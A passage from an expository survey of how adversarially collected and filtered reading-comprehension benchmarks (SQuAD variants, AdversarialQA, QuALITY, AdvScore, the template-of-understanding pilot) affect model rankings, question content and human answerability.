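One likely reason is that the models' scores were much further apart to begin with. Without the two weakest models, scores on the full Cosmos QA test ran from 58 to 88 percent, compared with 81 to 91 on MNLI, and larger gaps are harder to reverse. This is only mildly encouraging for designers, because models still had plenty of room to improve on Cosmos QA and it didn't need filtering as much. Filtering changed the ranking most on MNLI and SNLI, where scores were already high and close together, which is when designers are most likely to want it. Cosmos QA also lacks the individual human labels that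 the team used to measure disagreement on MNLI and SNLI, so nobody knows whether filtering favoured disputed questions there too.

Phang and colleagues ran a smaller test on questions that people had written to fool a live model, called the adversary. They trained models on SQuAD and tested them on the three AdversarialQA sets. All the models scored lower as the adversary got stronger, and the scores of the models used as adversaries seemed to drop somewhat more than those of other models. Stronger models still did better overall. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it.

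These results fit the earlier finding that retrained copies of an adversary still miss most of the questions the original missed. But only two of the tested models, BERT and RoBERTa, had served as adversaries for these datasets, and neither was among the strongest. Phang and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions about adversarial collection from so few cases.

People wrote the questions in DROP to make BiDAF fail, yet Liu and colleagues found that DROP's rankings mostly matched SQuAD's. They trained each approach on DROP's own questions before testing it, which may have reduced the disadvantage of resembling BiDAF. BiDAF was also old and weak, which suggests that designers could compromise by choosing an adversary well behind the models they want to compare. Such an adversary can still make a test harder, as when filtering SNLI with ESIM cut RoBERTa's score by almost 14 points.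 The test would leave less room for improvement than one built with the best available model, but it would probably rank the leading models more reliably.

### Correcting the score for difficulty

Another possibility is to keep the hard questions and correct the score afterwards. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed this in 2023 in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*. They sort questions into levels of difficulty, using the average error of a group of earlier models, and calculate a model's accuracy at each level. If p(h) is the share of questions at level h and R(h) is the model's accuracy there, then

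overall score = Σₕ p(h) × R(h)

Suppose 80 percent of the original questions are easy and 20 percent are hard, and a model gets 95 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Its overall score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84. If a designer changes the mix so that half the questions are hard, the score falls to 67.5, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who knows the original shares can recover the 84 by putting them back into the formula.

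Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network on a mixture of half randomly sampled images and half unusually hard ones. It scored 69.1 percent on a test with the same mixture. The formula predicted a score of 76.4 percent on the original images, and the network scored 76.7 percent.

The correction works only if the hard questions are a fair sample of all the questions at their level. When the team also evened out the number of hard images in each category, this condition no longer held, and one predicted score for a dataset of clothing pictures was 78.8, compared with an actual score of 75.0.

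Selecting one model's failures breaks the condition much more severely. In the example with 100 questions, model A gets none of the 20 selected questions right, so its accuracy is zero at every level of difficulty, and no set of weights can recover its true score of 80. The correction, which nobody in this study tried on text, could help a designer who takes a random sample of questions that many models find hard, but it can't undo selection against a particular model.

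### A filter that held back one model but not a stronger one

All the models that Phang and colleagues tested are now obsolete. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, August 2026, with additions in November) used much newer ones to test whether filtering with one model removes shortcuts that other models can use. The study used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. The questions have no passages, so they test legal knowledge, not reading comprehension.

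Ovcharov showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options for each item but hid the question. The model answered each item eight times, with the options shuffled each time, and Ovcharov removed items that it got right at least five times. That left 8,128 items. With the question hidden, Haiku 4.5 got 20.4 percent of these right, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Ovcharov did not use for filtering, got 51.5 percent.

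Some models tend to choose one letter, which can raise their score even if they don't understand the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92 percent of items and scored 29.2 percent because A was the right answer unusually often. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model would be expected to get from its letter preferences alone. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above its expected score, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models not used in the filtering scored at most about 3 points above theirs.

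The questions and answers had been public since 2024, so strong models might have memorised them. Ovcharov tested for this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 percent of cases, which suggests some exposure, but it was no better at guessing the answers to those items than to others. Testing a strong model trained before the questions were published would have been a better check, but none was available.

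The filter found a real weakness in the exam. With the question hidden, 11 of the 12 other models in the August test answered between 52 and 79 percent of the removed items correctly, so most of the giveaways that helped Haiku 4.5 helped them too. The filter couldn't detect giveaways that only a stronger model can use.

It is debatable whether these count as shortcuts. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "various everyday transactions". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question, which takes legal knowledge but doesn't show that the model can apply the law to the question. A multiple-choice reading test could have the same fault if one option were more plausible than the rest whatever the passage said. SQuAD avoids this version of the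 problem because it offers no options.

A small change in format can be more reliable than filtering was at preventing models from answering correctly without seeing the question. LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss law exams, includes questions with four options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8 percent on these, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

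Ovcharov's result comes from one exam and one filtering model, and it is more about the questions left after filtering than about how models rank. But it shows that a low score for the filtering model is weak evidence of how other models will do. Ovcharov advises designers to filter with several models from different companies, but didn't test whether that works.

### Whether a panel of models solves the problem

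Li tested panels of models, though not on SQuAD-style reading comprehension, and found that a model's own vote lowers its score on a test filtered by majority vote. This penalty shrinks as the panel grows. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but the penalty fell more slowly on MMLU.

A large panel doesn't remove the penalty a model takes from other panel members in its own family. Li also measured how much more a model lost when those members' votes counted along with its own. As panels grew, the penalty from the model's own vote shrank, but this extra loss didn't. It stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU and never exceeded 0.25 on BigCodeBench. Larger random panels tend to include more members of the same family, so the designer has to choose for variety as well as size.

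Some of the penalty comes from using the same answers twice, once to select the questions and again to score the model. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with detailed instructions and one with a short request. When questions were selected by a vote based on eight models' answers to the detailed version, those models lost about 4.1 points on that version but only 1.2 on the short version. Scoring the models on new answers would therefore remove much of the penalty.

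Li also studied MMLU-Pro, a released, harder version of MMLU whose makers chose their panel of models rather than drawing it at random. They removed questions that more than half of the panel's eight models answered correctly, and a later review removed others. Li ranked 75 systems on all the original MMLU questions and again on only those that survived. The two rankings ordered 261 of the 2,775 pairs of systems differently, compared with between 16 and 39 pairs for most random selections of the same number of questions.

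Most of this apparent distortion was among systems that were practically guessing. The weaker systems scored between 24 and 27 percent on the surviving questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30 percent, only 7 of 595 pairs changed places, which is no more than random selection would produce. This supports Phang and colleagues' explanation for part of the disorder in their own rankings.

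Systems related to the panel did worse. Four of the eight panel members came from Meta's Llama 2 family. When Li added 79 systems that other developers had derived from panel members, 36 pairs showed a reversal too large to attribute to chance. In every pair, the system that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. Because of the later review, it is impossible to say how much of this the panel caused, but a panel dominated by one family would produce this pattern.

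The results for BigCodeBench-Hard are more favourable to selecting questions with a panel of models. This subset of BigCodeBench contains tasks that met several criteria, one of which was that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved them. Li found that 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order between the full benchmark and the subset. Random subsets of the same size usually reorder between 615 and 975 pairs, so the selection may have done no more harm to the ranking than shortening the test at random would have.

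Choosing panel models from different companies reduces the bias against those companies' other models, but doesn't eliminate it. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, used a panel with one model from each of five companies. It checked for bias by scoring a company's models on only the questions that would have qualified without that company's vote. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.12 and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. The gains remained after excluding the panel models themselves, so their votes had also lowered the scores of other models from the same companies.

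*ArenaBencher* (2025) reports better results for a related method, in which a program rewrites questions using feedback from several models. The new questions were harder for all the models, and the losses were spread at least as evenly as before by the study's own measure of fairness. This is some evidence that using several models spreads the losses among them, but not that the resulting ranking is correct.

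An adversarial test set may still rank models unfairly after newer versions replace the models used to build it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) revised a set of reasoning tasks until its reference models did poorly on them. It acknowledges that this may not allow a fair comparison between those models and others, but expects the problem to disappear when newer versions of the reference models arrive. But these versions are related to the reference models, and the evidence from *M-GATE* and MMLU-Pro suggests that related models can share some of the disadvantage.

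A stricter remedy is to use separate sets of models for choosing the questions and for the ranking. Zheng and Yang do this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026). They divide models by owner, use the models from half the owners to choose questions, score the models from the other half, then swap. They select questions that don't favour any family among models of equal ability, rather than questions that models fail. According to Li, pairs of models with almost equal scores changed places more often under this method than with comparable random questions, but the overall ranking stayed much the same.

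This removes the penalty for a model's own vote, because no model helps choose the questions it is scored on. It may still penalize a model for the votes of related models, since different owners often build on the same base model, as many have with Llama 2. Panels also don't solve the problem of disputed answers. Phang and colleagues expected an ensemble of adversaries to still select too many examples that people disagree about, because every adversary they tried had done so.

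A panel therefore reduces the unfairness but doesn't eliminate it, and readers of a ranking need to know which models were on the panel. Li recommends that designers publish the panel's members, their model families and the voting rule, and keep a record of how each member answered each question. Anyone comparing models could then report results separately for panel members and other models from the same families.

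## What the selected questions ask and whether people can answer them

Fair rankings would not settle whether benchmarks should be built from questions that models fail, because a benchmark could rank every model correctly using questions that nobody needs answered. Several teams have read samples of the selected questions, sorted them by what they ask, and checked whether other people can answer them.

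### Less copying and more inference

Bartolo and colleagues labelled the kinds of comprehension required by each question in their samples of 100 per dataset. They knew of no accepted list of labels, so they made their own list of 13. Questions that fooled a model used more paraphrase than SQuAD's. They also required more outside knowledge and more steps of inference, and both increased with the strength of the model. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions that fooled BiDAF and 2.0 in those that fooled RoBERTa.

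The extra paraphrase is clearly useful. A doctor who wants to know why a patient isn't on the standard treatment won't phrase the question in the words of a colleague's notes, so software that relies on shared words will often miss the answer. The value of extra steps is less certain, since Dunietz and colleagues argue that users don't care how many steps an answer takes. Questions labeled as needing outside knowledge may or may not be useful, because the label covers two kinds. Some need knowledge that is part of understanding the text, such as the fact that rain falls outdoors in the story about Rover. Others depend on an obscure fact and test memory instead.

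A small share of the adversarial questions required the reader to infer a place or time that the passage only implied, which SQuAD's questions rarely did. Place and time are two of the four groups in Dunietz and colleagues' template of understanding, so writing questions to defeat a model can push writers towards content they want, even though nobody told the writers to cover it.

The content of the questions also depends on the adversary. In the sample, comparison questions made up 11 percent of BiDAF's failures, but 1 percent of BERT's and 3 percent of RoBERTa's. BiDAF was much worse at them. On DROP, where 60 percent of the sampled questions involve a comparison, BiDAF reached an F1 of 8.6 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, compared with 28.9 for BERT and 39.4 for RoBERTa. People writing against the better models mostly stopped asking for comparisons, although users presumably needed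 them just as much.

### Fewer dates and people

Kaushik and colleagues provide stronger evidence about causes because they assigned their writers at random. The table shows counts of the first words of questions in their three development sets for BERT, each with 1,130 questions. The "random" questions again include failed attempts to fool BERT.

| First word | Fooled BERT | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
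| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

With BERT as the adversary, the number of questions beginning with "when" fell by 45 because writers were trying to fool the model, and by another 53 because the dataset kept only the questions that succeeded. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was already good at answering questions about dates and people, and that writers noticed and asked about other things. With ELECTRA as the adversary, the number of questions about dates also fell, from 223 in the set written without an adversary to 157 in a random sample of questions written to fool the model and 86 among those that succeeded.

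This loss matters mainly in a test. The lawyer in Dunietz's hunter example mostly has to establish who did what and when, and the cancer patient's doctor needs to know the order of her treatments.

With BERT, by contrast, numerical reasoning was less common in the standard questions. In samples of 100, 7 of the standard questions required it, compared with 18 of the random ones and 11 of those that fooled BERT. The difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance, but 18 is harder to explain that way. With ELECTRA, the corresponding counts were 10, 9 and 8, so there was no such shift. Numerical questions matter much more for a tool that reads financial reports than for one that reads witness statements, but the intended use did not influence how many the writers produced.

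A few question writers asked about the passage's text rather than its content. One asked for the number that is "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The instructions forbade such questions, and reviewers removed most of them, but some remain in the data. Models may well get these questions wrong, but readers seem unlikely to ask them.

Kaushik and colleagues warn that the bonus skews the questions by rewarding people for quickly producing whatever fools the model. They suggest giving writers existing questions to edit until the model fails. Writers would then have to keep to the original question's subject, so the method would be only as useful as the questions it started with.

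### Hard questions about easy passages

Designers could instead try to make questions harder by choosing difficult texts, which might distort the benchmark less. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, tested whether difficult texts produce harder questions, using 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, Slate magazine, Wikipedia and graduate admission exams. Half the questions were collected in the standard way. For the other half, writers had up to three attempts to fool UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets. The team measured difficulty as people's accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight other models, so a question that both people and models get wrong doesn't count as hard.

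Difficult passages did not produce harder questions. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.01 with passage length and −0.08 with reading level, so simpler passages had very slightly harder questions. On questions with high agreement among checkers, the gap between people and models was largest for the children's stories, at 21.1 points, and smallest for Slate, at 11.0. Sugawara and colleagues call the variation between sources small, but a ten-point difference is not negligible, and it runs opposite to what they had expected.

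The source of a passage did affect what people asked about. Technical passages led to more questions about logic, stories to more about place and time, and opinion pieces to more about the author's attitude. Test designers can therefore get some of the kinds of questions they need by choosing suitable texts.

Using a live model changed the questions' content more, and for the worse. Among the 980 questions the team labelled by hand, non-factoid questions, which include those about why or how something happened, made up 40.0 percent with standard collection and 17.3 percent with the live model. Numerical questions rose from 3.7 to 11.6 percent, and questions about which statement is true rose from 22.2 to 38.4 percent. Many of the hard questions were generic and would fit any passage, such as "which of the following is correct?"

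Bartolo and colleagues had found the opposite for "why" questions, which were more common in their adversarial sets than in SQuAD. The results probably differ because of what the writers would have asked without a model to fool. SQuAD's writers asked mostly for names, dates and other short facts, so almost any pressure added variety. The 2022 study gave its writers examples of good questions, about characters' motives or the consequences of events, and those with no model to fool mostly followed the examples. Writers who had to fool a model found quicker ways to earn the bonus. Using a live model may therefore improve the questions when the instructions are careless, but make them worse when the instructions already explain carefully what to ask.

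### What the human checks found

Questions can also be hard because they are faulty. Bartolo and colleagues gave each of their development and test questions to three more people and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them matched the original answer. They discarded the rest, along with all the work of any writer whose questions failed this check more than half the time. The table shows the share of questions that passed and the F1 of one randomly chosen checker on the test questions. For comparison, it also shows the scores of BERT and RoBERTa after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets.

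| Questions that fooled | Answerable | People | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 87.95% | 78.5 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 85.41% | 76.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 82.63% | 73.7 | 54.2 | 52.7 |

People did worse as the adversary got stronger, but models' scores fell much more. From the first row to the last, human scores fell 4.8 points and BERT's fell 16.8, although BERT was not the adversary for the last set. The human scores are probably a little too high, because they come from the same checkers whose answers decided which questions were kept.

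The whole decline in the share of answerable questions could come from harder questions or from more bad ones, and three answers per question can't separate the two. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the check discards some valid questions. If every question were sound and each checker had an even chance of matching the answer, all three would miss 12.5 percent of the questions, about what happened with BiDAF. If each checker's chance fell to 44 percent, all three would miss 17.6 percent, about what happened with RoBERTa. The training questions did not go through this check, so any bad ones are still there.

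The 2022 study found a similar pattern. At least one of two checkers chose the official answer for 92.0 percent of the standard questions and 88.7 percent of the adversarial ones. This is a lenient test, because at least one of two people guessing at random among four options would choose the official answer 44 percent of the time. Both checkers chose the official answer for 68.7 percent of the standard questions and 62.7 percent of the adversarial ones.

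On the questions that passed the lenient test, people answered 89.0 percent of standard questions and 85.7 percent of adversarial ones correctly, while the eight models averaged 81.6 and 67.4 percent. The gap between people and models was 7.5 points on standard questions and 18.3 on adversarial ones. Faulty questions don't seem to explain the wider gap, because the models' loss did not shrink on questions that both checkers got right. It was 14.7 points there, compared with 14.2 on the wider set. Adversarial collection produces more questionable items, as AFLite did, but it also produces many sound questions that people can answer and models of the time could not.

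### Telling hard questions from bad ones

Success rates alone can't identify the bad questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* gives the example of "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are reasonable answers. People might get it right as often as "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but unambiguous. However, knowledgeable people do better than others on the hard question, while on the ambiguous one they are about as likely as anyone else to give the answer the writer had in mind.

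Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes use of this. The version in the paper gives each person or model i a skill βᵢ, and each question j a difficulty θⱼ and a discrimination γⱼ. Then

P(i answers j correctly) = σ(γⱼ × (βᵢ − θⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Someone whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The question's discrimination is how quickly that chance rises with skill. It is high for a good question and near zero for one where skill makes no difference. A computer estimates skill, difficulty and discrimination together from a record of who answered which questions correctly.

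The paper's measure, AdvScore, combines three quantities for each question:

- **The margin, μ,** is the chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and the average skill of those members represents the group.
- **The disagreement, δ,** is how far the chances of the most expert people typically lie from their mean. Experts here are at least one standard deviation above the human average.
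- **The discrimination term, κ,** is a bonus for questions that separate strong from weak. The paper derives it from an integral over all levels of skill, but for this formula the integral is simply γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The table shows how the score is calculated for a clear question and for an ambiguous one that is otherwise the same. In this invented example, both questions have a difficulty of 1, skilled people have a skill of 1.5, skilled models have a skill of 0.5, and two experts have skills of 2 and 3.

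| | Clear question, γ = 2 | Ambiguous question, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people's chance | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Skilled models' chance | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Margin μ | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Disagreement δ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination term κ | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| AdvScore | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The ambiguous question correctly gets a low score, but the discount for disagreement barely contributes to that. The formula calculates disagreement from the experts' predicted chances instead of their actual answers. If the experts split evenly over an ambiguous question, the model predicts a chance near 50 percent for all of them, which counts as agreement. The discount is larger for the clear question. It is also weak, removing at most a third of the score, because δ can't exceed 0.5.

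Flawed questions can therefore keep a positive score. One asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The official answer is orange, but the sky has several colours. Two thirds of people gave the official answer, compared with 8 percent of models, and the question scored 0.188. The procedure also keeps γ above zero, so it cannot detect questions on which better-informed people do worse, a standard warning sign of a wrong answer key.

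The single scale of skill causes a larger problem. When γ is positive, the more skilled group has a better chance on every question, so the margin has the same sign throughout a dataset. This probably explains an odd result for Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions that each take two steps. One asks when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded. People got it right 45 percent of the time and models 17 percent, yet its margin was −0.365. The paper treats such cases as evidence that raw success rates mislead, but they may equally show that one scale can't represent people being better at some things and models at others, a difference that matters to a designer choosing individual questions.

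### Four datasets and five years of models

AdvScore makes more sense as a summary of a whole dataset, calculated by averaging over its questions. The paper compared four datasets, using answers from people and ten models.

| Dataset | What it asks | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia by expert writers working against live models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions, also written against live models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
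| FM2 | Whether claims are true | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Two of the four datasets intended to be adversarial were easier for skilled models than for skilled people. The paper also traced the scores from 2020 to 2024 by adding models in order of release. TrickMe started highest and fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle were below zero from 2022 on. AdvQA declined least, but it dates from 2023, and the newest models in the comparison are now more than two years old. The decline supports the critics' point that a model's failure on a question is a temporary reason to include it.

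The comparison favours AdvQA in two ways. First, the same team created the dataset and the measure, and paid prizes to the writers whose questions scored highest on it. Second, AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. The margin between people and models depends on which people take part, so a designer has to say whose ability the benchmark uses as its standard. The trivia sets also don't test reading comprehension in SQuAD's sense, because they provide no passage.

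Editing may have improved AdvQA's quality more than the formula did. Its writers submitted 399 questions, and 182 remained after an expert editor revised them and players flagged faults during live competitions.

### Hurried readers in place of a model

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, used people as the adversary. QuALITY is a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most of the 22 writers had a background in literature or teaching. They read each text in full and earned a bonus for questions that passed two checks:

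1. Five people saw the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. Most of them had to get it wrong.
2. Three or five other people read the whole text without a time limit. Most of them had to get it right and to judge the question clear and answerable.

Questions that passed both checks form the hard subset, which is 49.9 percent of the dataset. The rest passed only the second check. Pang and colleagues had writers aim for questions that hurried people, rather than models, would get wrong. Models of the time did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned little from their failures, and the team also wanted to avoid a test biased against particular models. They reasoned that writers can more easily predict what a hurried person will get wrong than what a model will.

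Selecting questions this way barely changed their content. QuALITY's hard subset has 34 "when" questions and the rest of the dataset has 35, while the counts for "why" questions are 825 and 832. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, keeping only the questions that fooled BERT cut "when" questions by half. In a sample of 500 questions from QuALITY, the most common types asked for a description, a reason or an interpretation. These are closer to what Dunietz and colleagues want than the typical SQuAD question, but much of this is due to QuALITY's careful writers, and the dataset cost $9.10 per question.

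Scoring models only on the hard questions also barely changes their ranking. NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard, run by the New York University group behind the dataset, lists 15 systems with scores on the full test and on the hard subset. Only one of the 105 pairs of systems changes order, and those two systems are 0.2 points apart on the full test. This is encouraging but not a demanding check, because the hard questions make up half of the full test and the systems' scores are widely spread, from 31 to 83 percent.

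A majority vote of three new readers was right on 97.0 percent of the easier questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones. Individual readers judged the easier questions clear 95.1 percent of the time and the hard ones 92.8 percent of the time. So the method still collects some doubtful questions, but the second check limits their number.

Hurried people also miss shortcuts that models can use. The best model in the original paper scored 55.4 percent with extracts from the text and 43.3 percent with no text, while guessing would score 25 percent. Even on the hard subset, it scored 38.2 percent without the text. The questions and options therefore contained clues to some answers, and people rushing to search 5,000 tokens had no reason to look for them. A designer could use a model to detect such clues without letting it decide which questions are hard.

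The leaderboard was last updated in September 2024, when the best system had reached 83.1 percent, so it doesn't cover current models. In *LongBench v2* (2025), a test on long documents, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 57.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 53.7 percent for human experts limited to 15 minutes per question. By AdvScore's standard, those questions were no longer adversarial, though they might still have been good.

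Low human scores also make faults harder to detect. The model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built a long-document test from questions that three weaker models failed. It used weaker models so that the selection would not be biased against the leading ones. Individual testers typically got 40 to 60 percent right at the first attempt. When people miss about half of the sound questions, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that a question is faulty. A better check would be to show people the official answer with its evidence and ask whether the text supports it, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

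### Whether anyone needs the answers

Human checks deal fairly well with Bowman and Dahl's complaint about disputed answers if the checkers have enough time and knowledge. Using people instead of a model to select the questions, as QuALITY does, also removes most of the unfairness towards one model and related models. Neither method addresses the objection from Dunietz and colleagues.

One AdvQA question asks what play you get by taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Those are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. The question has one of the higher scores in the set, at 0.27, and it shows something that people could do and models could not, but it would be hard to name an application that depends on that ability. Another 24 of the 182 questions work mainly by including information the reader doesn't need, which confuses the models.

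Requiring a gap between people and models also excludes important questions. If both can identify where the hunter was when he broke his wrist, the question adds nothing to the gap, even though the legal case depends on the answer and the next system might get it wrong. The requirement also rules out tasks that few people could do in the time available, such as comparing a thousand patient histories, which may be the best reason to use software.

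QuALITY chose its texts for having a permissive licence, sufficient length and enough complexity to support difficult questions. It made sure that careful readers could answer the questions, and many readers would care about the ones on motives and reasons. But it did not start from what a reader of those stories should know by the end. Artificial Analysis asked its writers for practical questions, which is a step in that direction, but how well this works depends on how well the writers know what users need.

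## Tests built from a statement of what should be understood

Dunietz and colleagues tried out their proposal on two short stories. They wrote down what a reader should grasp from each story, turned those statements into multiple-choice questions, and gave the questions to a leading model of the time. Other researchers have also started by deciding what to test, but most listed abilities, such as handling "before" and "after", rather than the content of a particular kind of text.

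### Two stories and 201 questions

Both stories came from RACE, the dataset of English exams for Chinese school students. In one of them, Mr. Green is driving in the evening, looking for the Sun Hotel. He stops to ask an old man, who offers to show him the way and gets into the car. After twelve miles they reach the old man's small house. The man waits until then to explain that the hotel is nine miles back.

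One annotator filled in the template of understanding for each story and wrote a question for every statement. Several people then helped write wrong options designed to mislead a system that relies on shortcuts. Some differ from the right answer by a word or two, some reuse phrases from the passage, and some contain words that often appear alongside those in the question.

The test has 201 questions in 98 groups of two or more, and the questions in each group ask for the same information in different ways. For example, one question asks what actually happened when the two men drove together, and the answer is that they came to a small house. Another in the same group asks how the man's directions turned out, and the answer is that they led to where he wanted to go. About 71 percent of the questions are about causes and motives, and the rest are about place and time.

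The team tested XLNet, a language model from 2019 that they had further trained on RACE, where it scored 81.75 percent. Two colleagues with non-technical degrees also took the test.

| | Guessing | XLNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 15% | 37% | 96% |
| Place and time | 20% | 33% | 93% |
| Causes and motives | 13% | 38% | 97% |
| Groups with every question right | 4% | 20% | 93% |

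The questions have 5.1 options on average, so a single guess would be right about 20 percent of the time. The figure for guessing is lower because the team gave XLNet at most four options at once. They split longer lists into batches, put the right answer in each batch, and gave credit only if XLNet picked it in every batch.

XLNet did slightly worse on questions about place and time than on questions about causes and motives, although guessing works better for place and time. This fits the warning that designers shouldn't assume that models understand plain facts. But only about 58 questions concerned place and time, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

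Dunietz and colleagues call XLNet's performance brittle because it lost 17 points when every question in a group had to be right, while people lost only 3. Much of that contrast follows from their different accuracy on single questions. If mistakes on two questions are unrelated, the chance of getting both right is the square of the chance of getting one right, which is 0.96², or 92 percent, for people and 0.37², or 14 percent, for XLNet. People scored about what this calculation gives, and XLNet scored a little higher.

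The group score is still informative. If XLNet had learned some facts and not others, it would have answered either both versions of a question correctly or neither, and its group score would have stayed near 37 percent. Instead, around 30 of its 74 correct answers came from groups in which it got another version wrong.

### Why XLNet may have failed

With 201 questions, the 59-point gap between XLNet and the two people can't be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the pilot changed both the content of the questions and the difficulty of the options.

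A question about why Mr. Green stopped his car shows the problem. In RACE's own exam, the right answer is that he saw an old man, and the wrong ones are that he found a hotel, that he saw a friend and that the lights were red. In the pilot, the question is why he stopped the first time, and there are nine options. The right one is that stopping would let him ask the man something. One of the wrong ones is that he was driving along a road, which is true and comes almost directly from the passage. The pilot's question tests different content, because its answer is a purpose rather than a trigger. It also has more wrong options, and they are more tempting. If a model gets the exam's version right and the pilot's version wrong, we can't tell which change was responsible.

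The team could have separated the two by writing tempting options for RACE's questions about the same stories, or plain options for their own questions, but they did neither. The 81.75 percent can't replace that comparison because it is an average over the whole RACE test, not a score on these two stories.

XLNet may also have struggled because the questions were unlike those it had trained on. BERT did far better on Quoref after Dasigi and colleagues retrained it on that dataset's own questions. Dunietz and colleagues had only 201 questions, too few for a similar test. They argue that training on another existing dataset wouldn't have helped much, since none was much more systematic than RACE, and that other leading models were too similar to XLNet to do dramatically better. Both claims are plausible, but the pilot didn't test them.

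At least one of RACE's five questions about Mr. Green tests more than shallow understanding. It asks why the old man said nothing when they passed the hotel, and a reader has to see through the trick to answer that he wanted to get home. The pilot mainly adds questions about obvious things that examiners leave out. One asks why Mr. Green wanted to know where the hotel was, and the answer is that you usually need to know where a place is to get there.

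Dunietz and colleagues expected questions about such general knowledge to be especially hard for XLNet, but it did about as well on them as on other questions about causes and motives. Designers who specify content carefully can still misjudge which questions will be hard for a model, and they can find such mistakes by running it.

### What the pilot left untested

The pilot didn't measure whether systems that do better on the template are more useful. The paper's argument relies on applications such as screening a legal claim or finding patients for a trial, but nobody compared XLNet's score with its performance on either. The pilot also doesn't show that a test like this speeds up research. That would require evidence that developers who work towards the template end up with better systems than those who work towards harder questions.

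The low score still matters to the argument, because Dunietz and colleagues need headroom to persuade researchers that the template is a worthwhile target. A buyer, such as a hospital choosing software to read patient histories, would instead want to know whether the software meets a minimum standard, even if every product on the market does. A test with no headroom can still show that, though it can't show which product is best.

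The team also examined whether different people would fill in the template the same way. Five annotators worked through 12 stories while the team revised the guidelines. They agreed better on place after sketching each scene. Their accounts of time mostly agreed on what happened and in what order, but differed in which unstated events they included. Their explanations of causes and motives used similar facts and general rules but arranged them differently. Dunietz and colleagues report these as impressions and give no measure of agreement. They suggest handling the differences by merging several people's answers into one marking scheme that gives more weight to points more people mentioned.

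They don't consider multiple choice satisfactory in the long run, because the options give hints and real questions don't come with options. They would prefer to have people question a system freely about each point in the marking scheme, rewording a question whenever they suspect a shortcut. This would be expensive, since even the multiple-choice version needed about 100 questions per story, or around 10,000 for a benchmark with 100 stories.

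That may help explain why the idea hasn't spread far. In 2020 the team said they were working on larger datasets based on the template. A brief search found no full benchmark built from it and no newer scores on the pilot, though such work may exist under another name. The search did find *CogME* (2021), which cites the template in proposing a way to evaluate how well systems understand stories told in video. *CogME* argues that video needs quite different templates from text.

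### Small changes that reverse the answer

Contrast sets test stated abilities with less work, because they reuse existing questions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers who knew a dataset well to list what it was meant to test, then edit some of its examples so that the right answer changed. In one example, the passage describes a man named Tom as "now a dissolute alcoholic", and "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited version, Tom keeps very healthy habits, which makes that answer unlikely. A system that associates drinking with "every other night" regardless of the passage will get one of the two wrong.

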